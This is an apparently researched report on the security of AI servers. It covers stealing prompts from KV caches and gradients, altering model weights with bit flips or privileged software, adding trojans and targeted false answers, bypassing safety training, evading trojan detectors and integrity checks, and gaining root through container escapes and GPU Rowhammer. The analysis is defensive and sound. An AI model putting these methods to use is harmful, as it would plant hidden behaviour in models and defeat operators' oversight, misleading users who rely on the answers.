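A KV cache stores keys and values, which the model computes by multiplying a layer's activations by two weight matrices. In some older models these matrices are square, so an attacker can reverse the multiplication to recover the activations. Luo and colleagues recovered essentially all the text from the first layer of LLaMA-7B this way. Most newer models store shorter keys and values to save memory, and the reversal usually fails on them.

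The researchers' "collision" attack avoids this problem by testing candidate tokens in order, much as SipIt does. It starts with the tokens the model considers most likely, computes their cache entries in batches of 256, and accepts a candidate whose entry is unusually close to the stolen one. The basic version has about a 0.13% chance of accepting each wrong candidate it tests, so if 63 wrong candidates come before the right one, the chance of a mistake is about 8%. A mistake spoils the comparisons that follow. An attacker who first runs known texts through the model can set a better threshold for accepting candidates.

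The table shows how this improved version performed on prompts from real chatbot conversations. The score measures similarity in meaning, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Model that produced the cache | Weights the attacker had | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | Original Llama-3.1-8B | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
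| Llama-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

The cache from any single layer was enough for the attack. Having the right weights mattered much more, and the attack failed completely with the weights of a different model. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects users against a thief who has only the cache, but not against an operator who can also copy the weights.

Luo and colleagues found a cruder method that needs the cache from every layer. They loaded a stolen cache into the model and added the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The output had an average similarity of 0.58 to the original, which was enough to reveal the subject of many conversations.

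The researchers also propose a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices and shuffles the tokens within each block before the cache leaves the TEE. All three attacks then did no better than chance, and the model's accuracy did not fall. In their test, KV-Cloak added 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with about 3 seconds for standard AES encryption. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because the test used an unoptimised program and current processors have instructions that make AES much faster.

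### Adding noise and taking it away again

In Dong and colleagues' tests, noise that hid the prompt also ruined the answer, because it passed through the rest of the model. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, avoid this by removing the noise after each step. Their system keeps the user's text in a confidential VM on the processor and sends most of the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU. The processor adds a random vector *η* to the activations *x*, and the GPU multiplies the sum by a weight matrix *W*:

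*W*(*x* + *η*) = *Wx* + *Wη*

The processor subtracts *Wη*, which it calculated in advance, from the GPU's result to get *Wx*. It uses each *η* only once. This works only for operations such as matrix multiplication, so the confidential VM has to do the rest. The method protects only the prompts and answers, because the GPU holds the weights in plaintext.

SpliTEE builds on Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019. Slalom converts the activations to whole numbers in a fixed range and hides them completely with uniformly random numbers, but the conversion reduces accuracy. SpliTEE keeps the original number format and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which hides the activations only partly.

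The designers set the amount of noise using differential privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn about one part of the input. The standard deviation of the noise is Δ*f*/*ε*, where Δ*f* is an upper bound on how far the activations at one position can move when the token changes, and a smaller *ε* means more privacy. At *ε* = 1, an observer who sees one masked vector and guesses which of two equally likely tokens produced it can be right at most about 69% of the time.

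The guarantee is much weaker for a whole prompt. For *n* tokens, the privacy level rises to √*n* × *ε*, or 10 for a prompt of 100 tokens at *ε* = 1. That figure covers only one operation, but in Llama-3.2-3B the processor sends masked activations at three points in each of 28 layers. By the same rule, those 84 vectors raise the level for a single token from 1 to about 9, and the guarantee then no longer rules out an observer who is almost always right. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that covering every operation would take an overwhelming amount of noise, so they rely on tests of actual attacks.

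In those tests, a model trained to reconstruct prompts from what the GPU receives had an F1 score of 70% without noise. With noise at *ε* = 1, the score fell to 16%, below the 21% overlap between unrelated prompts. This is good evidence that the noise protects against that kind of attacker, but the reported attacks each use data from one point in the model or from one layer. None of them tests candidate tokens in order, as SipIt does, while combining the evidence from all layers. An operator with the weights could try this.

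At *ε* = 1, 84 of 100 answers matched the unprotected model's exactly over 200 tokens, and at *ε* = 10 all 100 did. The differences come from tiny rounding errors when the processor subtracts the noise. An adapted version of Slalom produced no identical answers, though most were close in meaning.

SpliTEE was about twice as fast as running the whole model in the confidential VM, but took about 8 times as long as an unprotected GPU. With SpliTEE, Qwen3-4B took 36 seconds to produce 800 tokens, compared with 83 seconds in the confidential VM alone. The models tested were small, and the comparison does not include GPUs with their own TEE.

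Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar split in Talaria, the system described in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*. They report that it cuts an attacker's token recovery from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34% without changing the model's output. But their masks are random combinations of a limited set of vectors that are also available to the GPU. These vectors can't cover every direction in the activations, so a GPU operator could apparently filter out the masks and see the activations' exact values along the remaining directions. How much text this would reveal depends on how many vectors the system uses.

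### What training memory reveals

During training, the most revealing data is again the easiest to read. Each server loads batches of training examples into main memory as text or token numbers, usually some time before the GPU needs them. An intruder who stays on one server can copy every batch that passes through it. In a run that uses 1,000 servers, this may be only a thousandth of the data, but the same memory often holds the password or key for the storage system that contains the rest. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at a task, memory may also contain the tasks, the attempts and the scoring code, which a competitor might value more than ordinary web text.

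Gradients can also reveal training examples. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han started with random data and adjusted it until it produced the same gradient as the real data. The result closely resembled the original images or text. Their work mainly concerned systems in which participants keep their data private and share only gradients.

Large batches make this much harder. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch:

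*G* = *δ*₁*x*₁ᵀ + *δ*₂*x*₂ᵀ + … + *δ*ₙ*x*ₙᵀ

Each *x* is the activation vector for one token, and each *δ* describes how the layer's output at that token should change. With a single token, every row of *G* is a multiple of *x*₁, so the gradient reveals the activations up to a scale factor. With more tokens, an attacker can still check whether a candidate's vector is a combination of the rows of *G*. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to recover exact text from gradients. The check stops working once the batch has about as many tokens as each vector has numbers, because almost any candidate then passes. That limit is 8,192 tokens for the 70-billion-weight example model, and developers commonly train large models on millions of tokens per step. According to Dong and colleagues, earlier gradient attacks on language models were tested with at most 7 billion weights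 and 512 tokens.

On an ordinary server, an intruder who can read the gradient can usually also read the batch, so gradient inversion is useful mainly when the gradient leaves the machine that holds the data, or when a TEE protects the data but not the gradient. Fine-tuning on a small set of private records is the riskiest case, because the batches can be small enough for the attack to work.

The optimizer's state mixes information from many batches. With a common setting, Adam updates its first running average as *m*ₜ = 0.9*m*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1*g*ₜ, where *g*ₜ is the newest gradient. After 50 further steps, a given gradient contributes only about 0.05% of the average, so an attacker can learn little about any single batch from one memory image. But with images taken just before and just after a step, an attacker can calculate the gradient as 10*m*ₜ − 9*m*ₜ₋₁, apart from rounding. With the optimizer's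 state, an attacker can also continue the training run from where it stopped more smoothly than with the weights alone.

Training programs regularly save checkpoints so that they can restart after a failure. A checkpoint usually contains the weights and the optimizer's state. A stolen checkpoint from late in a run may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and the developer may not yet have trained it to refuse dangerous requests. A series of checkpoints, together with the training program's settings, shows how the developer built the model.

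Inference exposes users more directly than large training runs do, because their prompts and answers pass through memory all day. Large training runs mostly expose the developer's own data and methods. Fine-tuning exposes outsiders about as directly as inference when a hospital or bank trains a model on its patients' or customers' records on a rented server. The data set may be small enough to fit in the server's memory, and the program typically goes through it several times, so an intruder has several chances to copy all of it.

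## Can privileged software change a running model without being noticed?

Software that can copy a model out of memory can usually write to the same memory. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated this on an NVIDIA computing platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Eclypsium's researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights, and the model then gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said a user would see no sign of it.

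In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael describe a conference demonstration in which they bypassed Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 data processing unit (DPU), installed malicious startup software on the card and launched a direct memory access (DMA) attack on the host from there. The attack uses the DPU's access to memory when certain protections are off. The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the server's DPU or baseboard management controller (BMC).

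An NVIDIA spokesperson pointed to memory access protections as a defence and told CNN that the company had found nothing in the scenarios that the industry didn't already know about. Eclypsium replied that such protections work only as well as they are configured. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes NVIDIA as Eclypsium's partner in the demonstration, so the two companies are not really opponents here. CNN also asked two independent hardware security experts. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches the subject, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology called it a fairly general attack path on modern infrastructure and agreed that solutions have to start much deeper in the system.

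Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection for firmware and hardware, but nobody CNN quoted disputes that the attack works. CNN didn't report how many weights the researchers changed or how well the model answered other questions afterwards. Published experiments show more about how small and well hidden such a change can be.

### What one flipped bit does

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and some of those bits matter far more than others. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give a fraction. For ordinary values, the number is:

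±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)

A weight of 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its stored exponent is 9, or 01001 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 11001, or 25, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2¹⁰, or about 1,311. The bfloat16 format, which is common for large models, has eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one multiplies this weight by 2¹²⁸.

| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.02 | 16-bit floating point | bfloat16 |
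|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.01999 | 0.02014 |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sign | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 1,311 | 7 × 10³⁶ |

A network can tolerate most of these changes. But a weight of 1,311 among neighbours of about 0.02 makes one of the layer's outputs enormous for almost any input, and later layers then use that output.

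In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. They did this from an ordinary program that shared the card with a victim program running image classifiers with 16-bit weights. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight cut the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Flips in the fraction bits lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in all five classifiers.

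*GPUHammer* tried 50 positions in each model and reported the most damaging, but eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the accuracy on average. The researchers found only eight vulnerable bits in the four banks of memory they tested, and none on an A100, a data-centre card. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data and can repair a single flipped bit, was switched off. Turning it on slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. *GPUHammer* recommended ECC as a defence, but *GPUThor* (2026) has since produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks and shows that ECC does not make these cards secure.

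ECC offers even less protection against privileged software, which can write to memory normally. The hardware then calculates correct check bits for the altered weight and treats it as valid. Privileged software can also change any bit of any weight, whereas a Rowhammer attacker is limited to the few bits that happen to flip.

Integer formats limit how far one bit flip can move a weight. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) note that an 8-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127, and they consider models that use such integers harder to attack. But the protection is modest. In their comparison, an earlier attack reduced an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B to a score of zero on three tests with one well-chosen flip.

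### Edits that change only chosen answers

Users would soon notice a ruined model. To stay hidden, an attacker has to change some answers and leave the rest alone.

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao et al., 2020) demonstrates programs for Linux and Windows that use administrator rights to find a running model's weights in memory and overwrite a few of them. This gave the model a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For images, the trigger was a small pattern of pixels in one corner.

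The researchers built a training set in which some images had the trigger and a false label. They calculated the gradient for every weight on this set and picked the weights with the largest gradients, since changing those should do the most to make the model fit this set. They then retrained only those weights. Changing 1,000 of an image classifier's 45.9 million weights (about 0.002%) made it label 92.8% of the images with the trigger as dogs, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.0% to 92.2%.

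Changing ten weights in each layer of a self-driving car's steering model made it turn right on 99.7% of images with the trigger, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. This is a loose measure, because the researchers counted any steering angle within 30 degrees of the target as correct. With only 1% of the original training data, the attack still met the researchers' standard for three of their four models and narrowly missed it for the fourth, a detector of malicious PDF files.

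*TBT* (2019) showed that several bit flips could put a trojan into a deployed image model. Guo and colleagues later extended targeted edits to language models. They searched for bits that would make the model give a particular false answer to each of two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the world's highest mountain. The search adds one flip at a time, scoring each candidate on how much closer it brings the model to the false answer and how much it harms performance on unrelated material. It rejects any flip that takes a weight outside the normal range for its layer, which rules out values like 7 × 10³⁶.

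In three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, 3 to 14 flips in the last layer were enough for both questions. The table shows how the choice of false answer affected one model, Qwen3-8B, with scores out of 100.

| False answer | Bits flipped | Reading test (DROP) | Maths test (GSM8K) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President: William Henry Harrison | 1 | 75 | 84 | 49 |
| President: "Sakiko" | 8 | 69 | 68 | 33 |
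| Mountain: Mount Chimborazo | 3 | 78 | 83 | 62 |
| Mountain: "Mount Anon" | 14 | 59 | 61 | 36 |
| Harrison and Chimborazo | 4 | 76 | 81 | 48 |
| "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" | 32 | 52 | 60 | 32 |

A plausible falsehood took fewer flips than an absurd one and did less damage to the model's other answers. Harrison was a president, though the ninth, so the model already assigned his name some probability. This helps an attacker, because readers are also less likely to question a plausible answer.

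The edits had side effects. Qwen3-8B scored 62 on general knowledge after the Chimborazo edit but 49 after the Harrison edit, so the single flip in the Harrison edit probably lowered its score by at least 13 points. An operator who regularly repeated the test would see the drop.

Other attacks aim for broader changes. *SilentStriker* (2025) uses about 50 bit flips to make a model fail at tasks while it still writes fluently. It also describes an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, which gets past a model's safety training with fewer than 25 flips and leaves its general performance largely intact. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one flip can make a model produce harmful text, including a statement that humans should be exterminated. These flips also reduced the models' average accuracy to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips, so an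 operator could easily have noticed them.

Most of these researchers kept the number of changes small because Rowhammer lets an attacker make only a few. Privileged software can overwrite any number of weights, or swap in a fine-tuned version of the same model, which would fit in the same space. The experiments therefore probably understate how precisely a privileged attacker could control a model's answers.

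Planning a precise edit normally requires a copy of the weights, which privileged software can make first. If the victim is running a version of a public model, the attacker may be able to plan the edit on the public model instead. *GPUBreach* used simple statistics of the weights in GPU memory, such as each layer's mean and spread, to identify which of four model families was running. The statistics of fine-tuned versions matched those of their base models almost perfectly. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attack that steers a language model without access to the victim's weights or data, using bit flips tested on an offline copy.

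### Changing the prompt, the cache or the choice of words

An attacker can also change the model's input or output without altering its weights. Adding a sentence to the standing instructions in main memory takes no knowledge of the weights, and users don't normally see those instructions. The attacker can just as directly rewrite the finished answer before the server encrypts it. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a way to verify an untrusted server's work, counts both as prompt tampering and notes that such attacks often change the text but not the model's internal numbers.

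Privileged software could also alter the short piece of code that picks each token. At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and this code turns the scores into probabilities and selects a token. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an unaltered Llama-3.1-8B that is about to name the first president gives "George" a score of 26.4 and "John" a score of 17.4. The difference of 9 makes "George" about *e*⁹, or 8,100, times as likely at the standard setting. Altered code could add 9 to the score for "John", which would make the two equally likely without changing any of the model's weights.

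*Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) lists both weights and shared KV caches as targets in cloud services. Many services compute the cache for a common opening, such as a system prompt, once and reuse it for every user. A change to that cache affects every conversation that starts from it until the server discards the cache.

### Tampering during training

A change made in memory to a running model disappears when the server reloads the weights from disk. A change made during training can end up in the finished model, which the developer will then sign and distribute.

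The attacker can alter a batch of training examples after the server has read it from storage. The stored data set stays clean, so auditing the files will not reveal the change. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) write in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that current methods cannot efficiently tie a trained model cryptographically to evidence about its training data, and that checks on the model alone may not reveal poisoned data. In reinforcement learning, the attacker could alter the scoring code so that it rewards the wrong behaviour.

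An attacker who controls one server has limited influence over a large training run. If 1,000 servers each calculate a gradient and the program averages them, the gradient from one server's altered batch makes up a thousandth of the average. The attacker could send an unusually large gradient, but training programs often scale those down. The attacker has far more influence over a small fine-tuning run, where one server may do all the training.

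Direct changes to the weights are easier to catch when every server keeps a full copy of the model. The copies should stay identical, so the operator can compare them and find the one that differs. But large runs often divide the weights among the servers to save memory. There may then be no second copy to compare, and the server that holds the altered part sends it to all the others.

### What the usual checks miss

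A company normally checks that a model is genuine by calculating a hash of the weights file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The server compares the hash with the publisher's and then loads the model.

The comparison can detect only changes made before the check. Spoczynski and Melara describe how, after the processor verifies the weights and sends them to the GPU, someone with access to GPU memory can change them before or during use. The file on disk still has the correct hash. They estimate that a processor can need several minutes to hash 100 GB, which discourages operators from repeating the check, and they say that monitoring after the first check is typically absent or limited.

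A program on the same server could keep checking the weights in memory, but it has to rely on the kernel to read that memory. A compromised kernel can give the checker a clean copy while the GPU uses the altered one. It can also pause the checker or change its result.

Faster hashing doesn't solve this problem. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the GPU, at less than a millisecond per gigabyte. Checking the 140 GB example model would then take under 0.14 seconds, so an operator could repeat the check throughout the day. But their design treats the host's operating system and hypervisor as untrusted, and its verification is tamper-proof only when combined with Intel's TDX Connect, which extends a TEE to the GPU. On an ordinary server, the host software that could alter the weights also controls the GPU that calculates the hash.

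Monitoring tools can fail even when the attacker has no privileged access. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that reports GPU usage and errors. An attacker could crash the tool without logging in, leaving the operator unable to see what the GPUs were doing. Researchers at the security company Lava found the tool open to the internet on more than 2,000 GPU servers, hundreds of which were vulnerable. NVIDIA has released a fix.

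Testing the model's answers is more useful, because it can reveal a change wherever in the system the attacker made it. A test quickly exposes broad damage. The accuracy of Costales and colleagues' image classifier fell by 2.8 percentage points, which would stand out in a test of 1,000 images, where chance variation is about 0.7 points. The change to their digit classifier would be much harder to detect, because accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.09 points, even though the classifier responded to the trigger 99.97% of the time.

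The trojan itself shows up only if a test happens to include the trigger. If a fraction *p* of prompts would set it off, the chance of finding it with *n* random prompts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including a trigger that occurs once in a million prompts. An attacker can make that chance much lower by choosing an odd phrase or a particular person's name as the trigger.

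Some detectors check inputs for triggers while the model is running. STRIP, for example, mixes each input image with random other images. Mixing makes the classification of a normal image uncertain, but a trigger tends to force the same answer whatever surrounds it, so STRIP flags inputs whose answers stay unusually steady. Costales and colleagues evaded STRIP by adding a penalty to their retraining, so that mixed images with the trigger produced the normal amount of uncertainty. In the digit classifier, this reduced the trigger's success rate to 95.2% and accuracy on ordinary digits to 97.4%. A routine test could detect that drop in accuracy.

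### Checking the weights from outside

A reliable checker has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control. It can use hashes to check the weights because they stay the same while the model is in service. After a clean start, the operator can record a hash for each block of GPU memory that holds weights, and a separate device can later hash the blocks again and compare. Spoczynski and Melara arrange these hashes in a tree, where each higher hash covers several below it, so the checker can test part of a model without reading the rest. Caches and activations change with every token, so the checker has no fixed value to compare them with.

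Such checks can miss brief changes. Suppose a device checks all the weights once an hour, at a random moment, and an attacker alters them for one minute and then restores them. The chance of catching the change is 1 in 60. If the checks ran on a fixed schedule, the attacker could avoid them every time.

*AttestLLM* (2025) applies random checks to language models on customers' own devices. A TEE on the device looks for a hidden watermark in the weights of randomly chosen layers, so the device's owner can't tell which layers it will examine. A protected timer tracks the checks, and if they stop, the hypervisor halts the applications. This protects the model against someone who controls the ordinary operating system, but not against a hostile hypervisor, because the system relies on the hypervisor to enforce the result.

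The DPU is an obvious place to run an outside checker in a data centre. NVIDIA's Argus monitoring software runs on its BlueField DPUs, and the company says attackers cannot see it even if they have compromised the host. That is an advantage over a program on the host. But Lyakhov and Michael bypassed Secure Boot on a BlueField card, so the operator has to verify the DPU's own software before trusting its reports.

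The checker also needs a way to read memory that the host can't redirect. If it reads the weights through the host's GPU driver, a compromised driver can return an unaltered copy.

NVIDIA's newest security product addresses a different danger from tampering with a running model. Its Sentry component runs on a chip and monitors for AI agents that go beyond their task, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026). A chatbot that gives bad advice about chest pain has not gone beyond its task in that sense.

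Another approach is to build the checks into the accelerator, so that it tests data each time it fetches it from memory. *SILK* (2026) does this with message authentication codes, short tags that can only be calculated with a secret key. Extra tags normally take up space and slow down memory, so SILK hides the weights' tags in the lowest bits of the weights themselves. It does this while the developer rounds the model to 4 bits, and adjusts other weights to offset the error. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by less than 0.4% on average. SILK also covers activations and KV caches, which a fixed hash cannot. The key would have to stay inside the chip, out of reach of the host's software, so an operator couldn't add this protection to an ordinary GPU with a software update.

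### Re-running answers on a second machine

An operator can check the server's answers instead of inspecting its memory. A gateway records a random sample of prompts and answers. A separate machine with a verified copy of the weights runs the same prompts and calculates how likely the true model was to produce each token of the recorded answer. This takes less work than generating the answer did, because the tokens are already known and the machine can process them together.

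The first-president question shows why this check can detect even a single altered answer. If the server's model outputs "John", the second machine finds that the true model would have output "George" about 8,100 times as often, and it can raise an alarm. The check works whether the attacker altered the weights, the cache or the sampling code, because each would produce the same improbable token.

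Tampering is harder to detect when several answers are reasonable. A model that estimates the chance of a war might say 10% once and 20% the next time, so one reply would not reveal a push towards higher figures. A second machine that runs the same model on the same prompt, with the same random numbers as the server, should choose nearly the same tokens, which makes a change easier to detect. Small differences remain because GPUs round differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process at once.

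*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies which differences are legitimate and develops two ways to estimate them, tested on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. The method is mainly meant to catch an attacker who smuggles the weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary answers, but it is also intended to detect other abnormal behaviour. The researchers say it adds little to the provider's costs.

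Re-running a sample of answers works well against a change that affects many users but poorly against one aimed at a single person, because the chance of checking an altered answer depends on how many were altered. If the operator re-runs 1% of all answers, an attacker who alters 300 has about a 95% chance of having at least one of them checked. For an attacker who alters only 10, the chance is about 10%.

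The records must also come from outside the suspect server. A compromised server could log the correct answer and send the user a different one. It could also log a prompt that the attacker had already altered, and the second machine would then find no mismatch. The gateway needs access to the user's original message and the answer actually sent, and the second machine needs its own copy of the standing instructions. This reduces privacy somewhat, because two more machines now hold users' conversations in readable form.

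### Recording who had access

Operators can also look for signs of the access an attack requires. Useful records include logins to the BMC and DPU, firmware updates, unexpected restarts and changes to security settings. NVIDIA's testers switched off Secure Boot through a BMC, and a record of that setting on another system would have shown the change. Eclypsium's attack works only when certain protections are off, so regularly checking that they are on is useful, and much simpler than examining billions of weights.

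The server should send these records to a separate system as they are made, since an intruder with root access can erase local logs. Even complete logs show only that someone had the opportunity to alter the model. To find out what was changed, investigators need a memory image taken before the server restarts, because a restart reloads clean weights from disk. Investigators could then use a forensic tool like AiP to recover the weights from the image and list every one that differs from the original file.

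## How does an attacker gain privileged access to an AI server?

Some people control an AI server's privileged software as part of their job. Everyone else has to break in, sometimes starting with only a rented container or a stolen password.

### People who already have access

A cloud company's engineers maintain the hypervisor and firmware on its servers. An employee who wanted to copy a customer's model would need privileged access to the machine that runs it, and large cloud companies limit and log that access. AWS says its current servers give staff no way to log in to the host. A government may also be able to order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data, in which case the people copying it would be fully authorized to do so.

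A customer that hosts someone else's model has more freedom, because it owns the machine, decides what to log, and can work for months without the model's owner finding out. In January 2024 a language model called "miqu" appeared online, and the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. The employee didn't need to read memory because the customer already had the weights file. Even if Mistral had encrypted the file and released the key only to the serving program, an employee with root access could have copied the weights from memory once the program had loaded them.

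Most administrators at an AI company who could read a server's memory could more easily copy the weights from storage. Memory access matters more at a company that encrypts the stored weights and withholds the decryption keys from the people who run the machines.

An outsider with an administrator's password can do what the administrator can. In July 2025, Google's threat analysts described how the criminal group UNC3944, also known as Scattered Spider, called companies' help desks, posed as employees and got the employees' passwords reset. The group then used those employees' accounts to take over the software that manages the companies' virtual machines.

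### Breaking out of a container

A container shares the host's kernel, so it relies on the host for access to a GPU. On NVIDIA systems the NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides that access, and part of it runs as root on the host while a container starts. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw that let the contents of a container influence this root program. Anyone who could get a GPU server to run a container of their choice could become root on the host and then read the memory of every other container on the machine.

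Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had a vulnerable copy of the toolkit. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. Wiz had found another escape in the same toolkit the year before (CVE-2024-0132), and NVIDIA's first fix for it was incomplete.

Many AI services make money by running containers that strangers supply. In 2024 the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Replicate, a company that runs customers' models, and used it to run code inside Replicate's systems. From there Wiz could have read or altered other customers' prompts and results. Replicate has since fixed the problem. A service can limit the damage by running each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine, so that an attacker who escapes a container has root only in that virtual machine.

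An attacker who takes over the serving program can read its weights and its users' prompts without privileged access. In August 2025 Wiz described a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that let an attacker take over the program remotely without logging in. Privileged access would also let the attacker reach the other models on the machine and hide better.

### Flipping bits in GPU page tables

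With Rowhammer, an attacker can start from an ordinary program on the GPU. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly opening one row of cells drains charge from the rows beside it. The chip restores every row's charge every 32 milliseconds, so the attacker has to drain enough charge to flip a bit before then. On the cards that *GPUThor* tested, the first flips took 12,300 to 15,800 openings.

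GDDR6 memory also has a defence that detects rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers evade it by also opening many decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks opened the decoys about as often as the rows next to their target, which wasted most of the available time. *GPUThor* describes a way to open the rows next to the target more often, up to 110,000 times per 32 milliseconds, without the defence detecting them.

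A flipped bit in a page table is far more useful to an attacker than one in ordinary data. The flip changes the physical address in one of the table's entries by a power of two. Suppose an entry in one of the attacker's page tables points to the attacker's own data at the 1,024 MB mark. If the bit worth 64 MB flips from 0 to 1, the entry points to the 1,088 MB mark instead. Before causing the flip, the attacker gets the driver to put another of the attacker's page tables there. After the flip, the attacker's program can edit that page table as if it were ordinary data to give itself access to any part of the GPU's memory.

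With this access, *GPUBreach* copied about 16 GB of weights from a language model running on the same GPU in around 1.5 minutes. In another test, it overwrote a single instruction in the GPU's copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library, and the accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The classifiers' weights had not changed, so a hash check on them would still have passed.

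An attacker can use the same page tables to reach the host's memory. Each entry has a field that sets whether the address is in GPU memory or main memory. When the attacker changes this field to main memory, the GPU fetches the data from there by DMA. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used this method to gain read and write access to all of the host's memory in an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials.

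That time does not include finding a suitable bit to flip. The flip has to fall in the right part of a page-table entry. The driver also keeps page tables and ordinary data in separate 2 MB blocks, so the flip has to reach across the boundary between them. About 9% of the flips that Hu and colleagues observed met both conditions. Their method produced 4.65 flips an hour on an average card, so an attacker would wait roughly two hours for a usable one. *GPUThor* cut the whole process, including the search, to between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes on all four cards tested with error correction off.

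In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues used a similar method to reach host memory and gain root access, extending the problem to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They found 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on an RTX A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

### What the IOMMU stops

The attacks by Hu and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues reach the host only if the IOMMU is off. Even when it is on, an attacker could read and alter other programs' data on the GPU, which holds the weights.

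*GPUBreach* gained root access to the host with the IOMMU on. Even then, the GPU can access the message buffers it shares with the driver, and the researchers found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. By altering a message, they made the driver write past the end of a buffer and into other kernel memory. NVIDIA could close this route by adding checks to the driver, but the attacker would still have access to the GPU's memory.

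The researchers confirmed that this part of the attack worked on driver versions from 545 to 580. They also tested it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, a data-centre card, using simulated bit flips because neither card produced real ones. The attack assumes the attacker can find out where the kernel keeps certain data, which usually requires a separate information leak.

The IOMMU is often off. An article quoted by Schneier says it is disabled by default in firmware settings, and *GPUThor* describes a disabled IOMMU as common on Ubuntu. The GeForge attack works only when the IOMMU is disabled, though Tom's Hardware misleadingly wrote that it works "even when IOMMU is disabled".

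If a guest has a whole card to itself, an attacker with an ordinary user account in the guest could become root there. With the IOMMU on, the attacker would still need a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host.

### What error correction stops

NVIDIA recommends turning on ECC to protect the A6000 and similar workstation cards against Rowhammer. *GPUThor* concludes from its tests that the cards store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. The check byte lets the hardware correct one flipped bit in the group and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, and the hardware then changes a correct bit and continues with corrupt data.

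*GPUThor*'s largest figures come from tests with ECC off. The researchers hammered four memory banks on each of four cards and found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. In these tests, 387 pairs and 2 triples of flips each fell within a single 16-byte group, where ECC could not have repaired them. Both triples and 306 of the pairs were on one card, the A5000.

The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a provider that did not allow it. In four banks of the A6000, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, at a rate of about one an hour, and one error that it missed. They used both kinds of error to become root on the host.

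The attack can succeed even when the error is detected, because the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop every program on the card, and the corrupted page table still works during that time. With the IOMMU off, the attackers needed less than one millisecond to give their own process root rights. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in a place suitable for the attack.

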